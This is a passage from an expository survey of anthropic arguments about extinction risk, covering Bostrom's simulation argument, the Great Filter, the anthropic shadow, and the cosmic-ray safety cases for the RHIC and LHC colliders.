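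Beard and Torres report that researchers in the field widely accept anthropic arguments of this kind, including Bostrom's simulation argument, while outsiders are mostly sceptical. A review from within the field, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), examined 67 published estimates of the chances of various catastrophes and rated the methods behind them. Doomsday and similar arguments scored well only on accessibility, because anyone can use them without data or a large team. They scored "Very Low", the bottom of a four-point scale, on rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness for policy.

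The review defines rigour as how well a method uses the limited evidence available, draws on different kinds of expertise and takes in new information. The doomsday argument is based on one number, a person's place in history, so it was bound to do badly on that test even if its logic were perfect. Researchers also can't use it to judge whether a treaty has made anyone safer.

The results also vary enormously. Beard and colleagues found that writers had used doomsday arguments to support both a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity will die out within 5,100 years and a 20% chance that it will not survive the next century. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, the chance of lasting 5,100 years would be

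0.8⁵¹ ≈ 0.00001, or about 1 in 90,000

whereas the first claim puts it above 97.5%. Part of the gap comes from using different versions of the argument, and part from different assumptions about how risk changes over time. Authors could show how much these choices matter by repeating the calculation with several sets of assumptions, but Beard and colleagues found that they seldom do.

They still see a possible use for such arguments in setting priors. Estimates of extinction risk depend so heavily on the prior that even a weak method of choosing one may be worth having. Gott's version could provide a prior, since it requires only the age of the species. Leslie's version is harder to use this way because it adjusts an existing prior, and a researcher who has already adjusted for birth rank must not do so again after adding the evidence about particular hazards.

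## The simulation argument and the Great Filter

Bostrom thought some other kinds of anthropic reasoning might work better than the doomsday argument, and his 2002 paper gave two examples. One starts from the possibility that we live in a computer simulation, and the other from the absence of any sign of alien civilisations.

### Three alternatives

A civilisation with enough computing power might simulate its own history in such detail that the people in the simulation were conscious. Bostrom called this an ancestor simulation. In a 2003 paper, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, he argued that at least one of three statements is true:

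1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a posthuman stage, when it could run such simulations.
2. Hardly any posthuman civilisations want to run many of them.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The simulations would cost very little on the planet-sized computer that Bostrom used in his estimates of future populations, which performs 10⁴² operations a second. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived for 50 years (1.6 × 10⁹ seconds) each and that simulating a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. Their entire mental history then takes

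10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 1.6 × 10³⁷ operations

which the computer could finish in 16 millionths of a second. Bostrom's own figure was less than one millionth, which would be right if a brain needs fewer than about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. If every history contains about the same number of people, there are pN simulated people for each real one. The fraction of people who live in simulations is therefore

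f = pN ÷ (pN + 1)

Suppose that only 1% of civilisations reach the posthuman stage and only 1% of those run simulations, but each of these runs a million. N is then 10,000 and pN is 100, so f is 100 ÷ 101, or about 99%. For f to be 1%, the product of the two fractions would have to be about one in 100 million, so at least one of them would have to be about one in 10,000 or less. This is why Bostrom offered only three alternatives.

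The formula contains a mistake that went unnoticed for years. In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) pointed out that it can fail when civilisations' histories differ greatly in population. For example, 99 civilisations might each reach the posthuman stage after 100 billion people have lived, and then each run 1,000 simulations of their past, while one other civilisation dies out after 10¹⁸ people have lived. The formula would put 99.9% of people in simulations, but the true figure would be about 1%, and all three of Bostrom's statements would be false.

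Bostrom and Kulczycki proposed two repairs. The first assumes that civilisations that run no simulations do not have astronomically larger populations before the posthuman stage than those that do. A factor of a million would be acceptable. If simulating civilisations typically had 100 billion people, the others would need an average of more than 10¹⁷ to violate this assumption, which would take about 100 million years at 20 billion people per generation. The second repair compares only people at the same point in history. For example, they ranked people by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history contains at most one person with rank one billion, so a very long history gets no extra weight. Either repair seems reasonable and preserves the argument's three alternatives.

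### Shutdown and early extinction

Bostrom concluded that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it could shut it down, either because of something we do or for reasons unrelated to us. He ranked shutdown third among the sudden ways humanity could die out, below nuclear war but above badly programmed superintelligence and engineered viruses. He offered the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion, but he thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave shutdown off the list until somebody refuted the simulation argument.

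The other conclusion applies to people who are sure that they are not in a simulation. They have ruled out the third alternative, so they must put more weight on the other two. Suppose someone gives the simulation a probability of 20% and the other two alternatives 40% each. If they then learn that they are real, the probability of extinction before the posthuman stage rises to

40 ÷ (40 + 40) = 50%

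The word "extinction" is too narrow, because p is also close to zero if civilisations survive but stagnate. Bostrom's broader wording in 2002 was that either we are almost certain never to reach the posthuman stage, or almost no posthuman civilisation contains people who run many ancestor simulations. The second possibility could be harmless, for instance if posthumans find such simulations cruel or boring.

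Later summaries often drop these alternatives. For example, *The Search for Technosignatures*, a 2026 review of ways to detect alien technology, attributes to Bostrom the conclusion that we are probably simulated, because simulated minds would vastly outnumber biological ones. It suggests looking for rounding errors in physical laws or signs of a finite computing grid. Finding none would be weak evidence that we are real, since a competent programmer could hide them.

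### Could a simulated person be conscious?

Bostrom assumed that a computer running the right program would be conscious whatever it was made of. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) returns to the philosopher John Searle's 1980 objection that a program might reproduce the structure of thought without creating anyone who thinks, just as simulating a storm makes nobody wet. Searle held that only brains, and machines with equivalent causal powers, could think.

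If Searle is right, anyone who is conscious is real, however many simulations other civilisations run. Both of Bostrom's conclusions then fail, because humanity could survive and run billions of simulations without making it any more likely that we are in one.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a version of Bostrom's assumption. It accepts that some simulations would not be conscious, but puts the burden on critics to specify what a simulated brain lacks. If consciousness depends on some physical process in the brain, the simulation must include that process too. This is a fair reply to the storm comparison, but it provides no positive evidence that simulated people would be conscious, and no experiment has settled the question.

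### From proportions to personal odds

Even if most people live in simulations, concluding that you probably do requires another step. Bostrom relied on a principle of indifference, under which, if a certain fraction of people with experiences like yours live in simulations and you have no other relevant information, your degree of belief that you do should equal that fraction. The principle is plausible, but critics have questioned whether we lack other relevant information.

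Birch (2013), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, objected that Bostrom doubts some evidence while trusting evidence of the same kind. To estimate how many simulations are possible, Bostrom needs to know the true physical limits of computers, yet he supposes that people can't tell whether their own bodies are biological. A simulated person might be wrong about both, because the programmers could have invented the laws of physics that person observes.

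Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, avoided this problem by asking what our evidence supports on the condition that we are real. Suppose that, if we are real, there is a 90% chance that nobody will simulate people like us and a 10% chance that simulated people will outnumber real ones by 100 to one. The expected ratio is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

and Thomas proved that the odds that we are simulated are then at least ten to one. To see why, give a weight of 9 to being real in a world without simulations and 1 to being real in a world with them. In a world with simulations, we are 100 times as likely to be simulated as real, so being simulated gets a weight of 100. The odds are 100 to 10.

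Much depends on what the 10% refers to. Someone might instead give a world with simulations a 10% chance before considering whether we are real. The same number then leads to a very different answer:

| Possibility | 10% chance of simulations if we are real | 10% chance of simulations overall |
|---|---|---|
| We are real and there are no simulations | 8% | 90% |
| We are real and there are simulations | 1% | 0.1% |
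| We are simulated | 91% | 9.9% |

In the last column, learning that we are real would cut the chance of simulations from 10% to about 0.1%. Bostrom's pessimistic conclusion rests on this reasoning. In the middle column, the chance would stay at 10%, so the pessimistic conclusion does not follow. Thomas has a good reason for starting from the case in which we are real, because our observations tell us much about the ground level of reality only in that case. But starting there also favours worlds with more observers, much as the self-indication assumption does, and people who reject that assumption may prefer the last column.

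Thomas's version can also produce large odds from small probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion simulated people for every real one gives an expected ratio of 1,000. Doubts about whether simulated people would be conscious would hardly matter, because halving that ratio still leaves 500. Anyone who distrusts the reasoning in Pascal's mugging has some reason to distrust this argument.

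Thomas disputes the common assumption that running simulations ourselves would show that we are probably in one. Suppose that a real civilisation creates 100 simulated worlds, that each of these creates 100 more, and that the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,100 are simulated, so the initial odds of being in a simulation are 10,100 to one. But only 101 worlds run simulations of their own, and 100 of those are simulated. Inhabitants who discover that their world runs simulations should therefore lower the odds to 100 to one.

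### Would anyone run the simulations?

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene argued that creating ancestor simulations could endanger their creators. If the creators are already in a simulation, each new simulation they run uses more of the original computer's capacity, and whoever controls that computer may shut them down to free capacity. P. S. Jenkins concluded that planning beyond the arrival of ancestor simulation technology would be futile, because our own simulation would probably end then.

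In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris used the same danger to support the second alternative. No civilisation can be certain that it is real, so each has a selfish reason not to create conscious simulated people. Even a few simulations are risky, because the people in them may create simulations of their own until the computer is overloaded. Harris also thought that civilisations advanced enough to run such simulations would have survived partly by taking such dangers seriously.

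If nearly all civilisations reason this way, Bostrom's conclusions become much weaker. Someone who assigns a 90% probability to the second alternative and 5% to each of the others would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction only from 5% to 5.3% on learning that they were real. However, almost every civilisation would have to be this prudent. If every civilisation reached the posthuman stage and only one in 1,000 ran simulations, but each of those ran a million, simulated people would still outnumber real ones by 1,000 to one.

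### The Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, and self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in a couple of million years. This apparent conflict between expectation and observation is the Fermi paradox. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, turned it into an argument about human survival. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through the universe:

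1. A suitable star system
2. Molecules that reproduce, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Our present stage
9. Rapid expansion into space

Nobody has seen the result of step nine, so at least one step must be extremely unlikely. Hanson called the whole barrier the Great Filter. Humanity has already been very lucky if the filter lies mostly in the past, but will almost certainly fail to expand if it lies mostly between our stage and expansion.

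The observable universe has about 10²² stars. If one star in a billion produces a civilisation like ours, there should be about 10¹³ of them. For none to become visible, the chance of getting from our stage to expansion would have to be around one in 10¹³ or less. If only one star in 10²² produces such a civilisation, we are probably alone, and the empty sky is not evidence about our future.

Hanson thought this argument was more secure than those of Gott and Leslie, because the need for a large filter depends less on extra assumptions. It still depends on an assumption about behaviour. Hanson expected some members of any competitive society to seek unused resources, and their descendants to outnumber those who stayed at home. He also expected them to change the places they settled enough for astronomers to notice.

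Hanson explained why the early appearance of life on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily. He imagined a burglar with one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks take, on average, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open, so the burglar will almost always fail. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about a quarter of an hour each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. Similarly, observers exist only on planets where every necessary step succeeded in time, so they can infer little about how hard a step was from how quickly it happened.

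### Why microbes on Mars would be bad news

Bostrom wrote in *Where Are They?* (2008) that he hoped Mars would turn out to be lifeless. If life had arisen independently on two planets around one star, it must have arisen millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin could not be the main part of the filter.

Suppose that the filter is equally likely to lie before simple life, between simple life and us, or ahead. Independent microbes on Mars would rule out the first possibility and raise the chance that it lies ahead from a third to a half. The fossil of a complex animal would also rule out most of the middle stretch. If a tenth of that stretch remained possible, the chance that the filter lies ahead would be

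1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

The life would have to have arisen separately from life on Earth, because meteorites might have carried microbes between Mars and Earth. In 2025 NASA scientists reported that a Martian rock contained minerals and textures that microbes might have produced, but they could not rule out a nonbiological cause.

Hanson (2021), in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, extended the point to living aliens. A modest civilisation a few light years away would show that others can reach our stage, but not that any can get past it. Only a vast civilisation, visible across space, would be reassuring in this respect, although it might be dangerous for other reasons.

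A future filter would have to stop almost every civilisation. If 99% of 10¹³ civilisations destroyed themselves, 100 billion would remain. Bostrom dismissed asteroids and volcanoes as candidates because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. He thought the most plausible candidate was a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and that nearly always destroys it. Hostile superintelligence is a weaker candidate than it first appears, because a machine that destroyed its makers might itself expand into space.

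A future filter also need not involve extinction. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) places it at the step of building a space industry that can expand without help from the home planet. A civilisation that never managed this could still live on its planet for a very long time. By contrast, *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes that the filter is depopulation. Falling birth rates are a poor candidate by Bostrom's test, because a single group that kept having large families could eventually repopulate its planet.

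### Replacing single numbers with ranges

Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which Frank Drake devised in 1961. It multiplies the rate of star formation by the fractions that pass each later stage, such as developing life, and by the average lifetime of a civilisation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

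Suppose there is a 50% chance that life starts easily, in which case the galaxy should have about 200 civilisations, and a 50% chance that life almost never starts, in which case there should be none. The average is 100. The chance of an empty galaxy is about one half, but someone who treats the average as a known rate will calculate it as e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and find the silence baffling.

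Sandberg and colleagues made the same point with nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the midpoints gives 0.1⁹, or one civilisation per billion stars, which is an average of 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. When they sampled the factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time, and a direct calculation agrees to within rounding. The average is still 100, but a few very crowded galaxies pull it up, and half of the samples have an expected number below about nine.

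They then applied the method to the real equation, both by recombining estimates from the published literature and by choosing their own ranges.

| Basis for the estimate | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, after allowing for the silence | 53% to 99.6% | 39% to 85% |

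The bottom row covers several interpretations of the silence. Astronomers have searched so few nearby stars that failing to detect signals from them is only weak evidence about the Great Filter. If one accepts that expanding civilisations would have settled our part of the galaxy, the fact that none has is much stronger evidence.

Most of their figures are correct. Recalculating the second row from the distributions they list gives 52% and about 39%. The printed formula for the chance of finding no civilisation within a given distance instead gives the chance of finding at least one. This looks like a misprint, because the results move in the right direction.

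Their choice of range for the origin of life matters more. They gave its rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, arguing that nobody knows how improbable the necessary chemistry was. With a standard deviation of 10 orders and everything else unchanged, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls only to about 41%, but the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls to about 10%. With five orders, the figures are about 31% and less than 1%. Being alone in the galaxy would therefore be unsurprising on a wide range of assumptions, but a substantial chance of being alone in the observable universe depends on great uncertainty about how life begins.

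This also affects estimates of where the filter lies. A civilisation's lifetime could vary from 100 years to ten billion, a range of eight orders of magnitude, while the rate at which life begins could vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude. When Sandberg and colleagues took account of the silence, their median estimate for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime fell by at most a factor of about two. They concluded that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, and only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

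They acknowledged that this would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) examines two of those steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. But nobody has come close to measuring how unlikely the whole sequence was.

Katja Grace reached the opposite conclusion in *SIA doomsday* by using the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to possibilities with more observers like us. Suppose the filter is equally likely to lie behind us or ahead, and that ten civilisations reach our stage if it lies behind and ten million do if it lies ahead. The assumption then makes it a million to one that the filter lies ahead. It cancels the doomsday argument but gives another reason to expect failure. Sandberg and colleagues did not apply this extra weight, so their optimism about the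 filter depends partly on the unresolved dispute over self-indication.

### What the arguments added to estimates

In their review, Beard and colleagues found that almost no published estimates of extinction risk used either argument. Several sources cite a 2006 working paper on the Fermi paradox by Robert Pisani, a statistician at Berkeley, as a calculation based on the Great Filter. Pisani never published it, and Beard and colleagues could not find a copy online.

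Bostrom considered both arguments before putting the chance of existential disaster at at least 25%, but he didn't show how much either changed the figure. The Great Filter probably added little, because he had concluded that it "cannot tell us very much" as long as so many past steps might have been improbable. He thought the simulation argument reduced the range of good futures people could reasonably expect, but he didn't estimate a probability of extinction from that.

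Even if we settled on a probability that we live in a simulation, we could not calculate the risk of a shutdown, because nobody has any evidence about how often simulators shut simulations down. Harris reports that Bostrom gave the simulation hypothesis a probability of about 20% and the philosopher David Chalmers about 25%. With Bostrom's figure, the risk to us is 0.2% a century if simulators shut down one simulation in 100 each century, and 10% if they shut down half.

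## What survival so far can show

Natural disasters, unlike simulation shutdowns, have left a record. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 200,000 years of asteroid impacts, eruptions, diseases and climate changes. If such events were likely to wipe out our species within a few thousand years, we would be very unlikely to be here, so the natural risk of extinction is probably low. Physicists used similar reasoning to decide whether two particle accelerators were safe to switch on.

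### A limit from the age of the species

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this inference into a number. If a species faces a constant extinction rate of μ a year, its chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

At a rate of 0.000069, or about one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is

e^(−0.000069 × 200,000) = e^(−13.8) ≈ one in a million

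At an extinction rate of one in 100 million a year, our species would almost certainly have survived until now. Our survival therefore favours that rate over one in 14,000 a year by about a million to one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that the natural risk is "almost guaranteed" to be below the higher rate, which is equivalent to about 0.7% a century. Accepting odds of ten to one lowers the limit to one in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% a century.

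The limit becomes stricter for anyone willing to count older ancestors as part of the same record.

| Start of the record | Annual limit at ten to one | Annual limit at a million to one |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago: modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years ago: similar fossils in Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 588,000 years ago: split from the Neanderthals | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
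| 2 million years ago: first members of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These odds measure the strength of the evidence, so someone who started out nearly certain of a high rate could still believe in one. But other evidence points to a low rate. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Even the highest fossil estimate the paper cites for a typical mammal species is about one extinction per 560,000 years. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

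Large volcanic eruptions are evidently survivable. One estimate has an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material every 17,000 years, which would break the ten-to-one limit if each one killed everybody. The worst eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened only 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived both before and after it.

### The anthropic shadow

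The obvious objection to inferring low risk from survival so far is the selection effect from Bostrom's indirect method, which is that nobody could look back on a past in which everyone died. Ćirković (2007) built a simple model of this effect in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) then argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes people underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. The "shadow" is the set of histories that would have left no observers.

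Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that a species survives it and goes on to study its past. Suppose that P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth:

- 500 have no catastrophe, and all of these still have observers.
- 500 have one, and 50 of these still have observers.

Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or one in 11, have a catastrophe in their past, although it happened on half of all the planets. In general,

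P(catastrophe given survival) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Dividing the true chance, P, by this figure gives the size of the error:

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q = (1 − 0.5 + 0.05) ÷ 0.1 = 5.5

Observers who assumed that the frequency in their own record was the true frequency would therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. If Q is 0.01, the factor is 50.5, and as Q approaches zero, it grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

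Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limit against this objection. They supposed that after the first humans appeared, some further development, such as language or writing, had to happen before anyone could study the past. If that development was a single chance event, it moves the limit from one in 14,000 to about one in 12,000 at most. The effect is small because in a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science must do so quickly. Suppose that extinction would come after 1,000 years on average, and science after a million. The species that develop science before dying out would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so a typical scientist there would find a past much shorter than humanity's 200,000 years.

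The limit does fail in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because then no observer could have a short past. They found this implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million (the paper gives one in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that humanity was that lucky can hardly rule out that science instead developed unusually early. Archaeologists have also found art and advanced tools in Africa from as long as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe, so the pace of development evidently varied a great deal.

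### Is survival itself evidence?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, went further and argued that the shadow makes no difference. On this view, the factor of 5.5 is correct as arithmetic but is the wrong measure, because it compares the true chance with what survivors will find in their records and leaves out what they can learn from having survived.

Take a species that has lasted 11 periods and finds traces of one eruption. It knows that each eruption has a 10% chance of sparing it, and wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in 11. The odds can be worked out in two steps:

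| Evidence | Which chance it favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| The species survived all 11 periods | One in 11 | 280 to 1 |
| Given survival, there was exactly one eruption | One in two | 4 to 1 |
| Both together | One in 11 | 72 to 1 |

A survivor who considers only the eruption record will conclude that eruptions are much commoner than they look, which is the anthropic shadow. But a species facing an even chance of eruption in every period would almost never have lasted 11 periods. Once the survivor counts that too, the best estimate is simply the observed frequency. The formula shows why. The chance of a history with k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to

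Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The last term doesn't depend on P, so it can't affect which value of P fits best. The best-fitting value is k ÷ n, as it would be for a coin that landed heads k times in n tosses.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow could reply that survival shouldn't count as evidence, because survivors could not have observed anything else. Someone who fishes with a net full of six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from failing to catch any. Thomas answered with the example of a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen Earth destroyed but did not, so it can treat Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence. The human's only additional information is that they are the one on Earth, which has no bearing on how often fatal eruptions happen.

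This reply looks right for the simple model, though one of its assumptions is disputable. Like Thomas's reply to the doomsday argument, it assumes that our beliefs should match known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist.

Some writers still defend the idea of an anthropic shadow. *A Pin and a Balloon* estimates that the shadow shortens Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases, which would still leave millions of years. It mainly warns that a sterilising disaster may be long overdue, so a small human action, such as a little more warming, could set it off. If Thomas is right, our survival gives no reason to think such a disaster is overdue.

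### Could an accelerator destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned in print that such a machine might conceivably make a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could pull in ordinary nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek called this "not plausible", but press inquiries surged, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The laboratory asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

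In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possibilities: a strangelet, a black hole that swallowed the Earth, and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay could happen if empty space is not in its lowest energy state. A violent enough collision might then start a change to a lower one that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

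The reviewers relied mainly on theory. A strangelet disaster, for example, would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to be dangerous, those lumps to carry a negative charge, and RHIC to be able to make one. Experts thought each of these unlikely. The reviewers also had evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that have been colliding with one another and with other matter for billions of years. If such collisions could cause a disaster, they should have done so already.

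For vacuum decay the numbers are overwhelming. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so the review put the chance that it would trigger a decay at no more than

2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The danger from strangelets was harder to rule out. The Moon has survived some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface. However, a cosmic ray arrives at enormous speed and hits a nucleus at rest, so any strangelet it makes keeps moving fast and would probably break up on the next nucleus it hits. RHIC's beams collide head on and could leave a strangelet almost motionless. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) calculated that, on pessimistic assumptions, the Moon's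 survival only limits the risk to about one in a thousand over five years.

They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, where the products can be slow. Any dangerous strangelets would drift into the clouds that form new stars, and would eventually make those stars explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years, which limits the risk from ten years of RHIC to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Jaffe and colleagues noted that this limit does not cover a strangelet that decays before it can reach a star but lasts long enough to do harm at RHIC. They thought this very unlikely, and saw no reason to delay the machine.

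### How small is small enough?

The physicist Adrian Kent thought that both groups had badly misjudged their own results. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the limits by the six billion people then alive:

- one in 50 million × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths
- one in 100,000 × 6 billion = 60,000 expected deaths

The second figure uses the weakest limit in the revised Brookhaven review. In the first version, that limit was ten times weaker, at one in 10,000, and the reviewers said it left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent objected.

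In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how the mistake might have arisen. On the weakest assumptions, if RHIC were sure to make one dangerous strangelet, the Moon would already have met about 10,000 of them, and its chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, a number small enough to make the collider seem safe. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of making one, the Moon would have met one on average, and its chance of surviving would have been e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000.

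These are limits on the risk, not estimates of it, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. He argued that a limit is reassuring only if people would accept a risk that high. In a world of about six billion people, a one in 50 million chance of killing everybody means 120 expected deaths, and no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But without a step like that, a one in 50 million chance of killing everybody looks no worse than the same chance of killing one person.

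To find a better standard, Kent turned to British rules for nuclear waste, which limit certain accidents to one in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people. Holding a disaster that kills six billion to the same standard gives

10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Counting future generations makes the standard far stricter. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for a billion years, and each person lived about a century, the loss would be 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the acceptable risk falls to 10⁻²² a year.

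Some people involved in the decision preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is lower than the risk of an asteroid big enough to threaten human extinction hitting the Earth. That risk is perhaps 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an industry which killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that many more people die of natural causes. A better objection to Kent's standard is that it leaves out the benefits of research, which might save many lives. He partly accepted this, but said Brookhaven should then have argued that the risk was worth taking, instead of calling it negligible.

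Kent assessed only the cosmic-ray limits and deliberately left aside the theoretical case, on which the reviewers mainly relied. His numbers therefore show that the limits alone could not justify the decision to run RHIC, but not that running it was too dangerous.

### Earth's late formation

The cosmic-ray argument also seems open to the objection behind the anthropic shadow. If vacuum decay had destroyed most of the universe, observers would exist only in the parts it had missed. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) wrote in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that our survival does not even rule out a typical region being sterilised every 10,000 years.

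To assess the risk from black holes and strangelets, Max Tegmark and Bostrom looked at other planets and stars. The other planets are still orbiting the Sun, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. This approach doesn't work for vacuum decay, which travels at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. For that risk, they used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

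Many habitable planets formed earlier than ours. If sterilising events were common, a planet that formed late would probably have had its region wiped out before it could produce anyone, so most observers would live on early planets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that equally many planets formed 5 and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and that life takes equally long to develop on both. If sterilisation strikes a region once in τ billion years on average, observers on the early planets outnumber those on the late ones by a factor of

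e^((9 − 5) ÷ τ)

This ratio is about 55 when τ is 1, so we would be very surprised to find ourselves on a late planet. If τ is 10, the ratio is about 1.5, and being on a late planet would not be unusual. Nobody knows how long life takes to develop, but that time affects both groups equally and cancels out.

Using a published model of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out an average gap of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and one of less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. They rounded the second result to a limit of one catastrophe per billion years. The Brookhaven review implied that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, which gives

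10⁻⁹ ÷ 1,000 = 10⁻¹² a year

At that limit, the expected number of deaths is below 0.01 a year, which would satisfy most people. That number is still 1,000 times Kent's standard for radiation risks.

Thomas thinks the indirect method was unnecessary. If we may count our region's survival for 13.7 billion years as evidence, the same 95% test puts the average gap at no less than 4.5 billion years, instead of 2.5 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom's figure is more cautious, so it's safe to use no matter which side is right about the anthropic shadow.

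### Black holes at the LHC

By 2008 CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine, and public worry had shifted to black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the safety case changed. CERN's 2003 report had relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. Almost all physicists accept the theory, but no experiment had directly detected the radiation, and some theorists had begun to ask whether it always occurs. The 2008 report put more weight on cosmic rays.

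Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, counted the cosmic rays that have hit the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision:

- Rate: 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second
- Area of the Earth: 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres
- Age of the Earth: 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds
- Total: about 3.5 × 10²²

The LHC's two largest detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions over the life of the experiment. Cosmic rays striking Earth have already produced the equivalent of more than 100,000 complete LHC programmes. For all the stars in the visible universe, the figure is about 10³¹.

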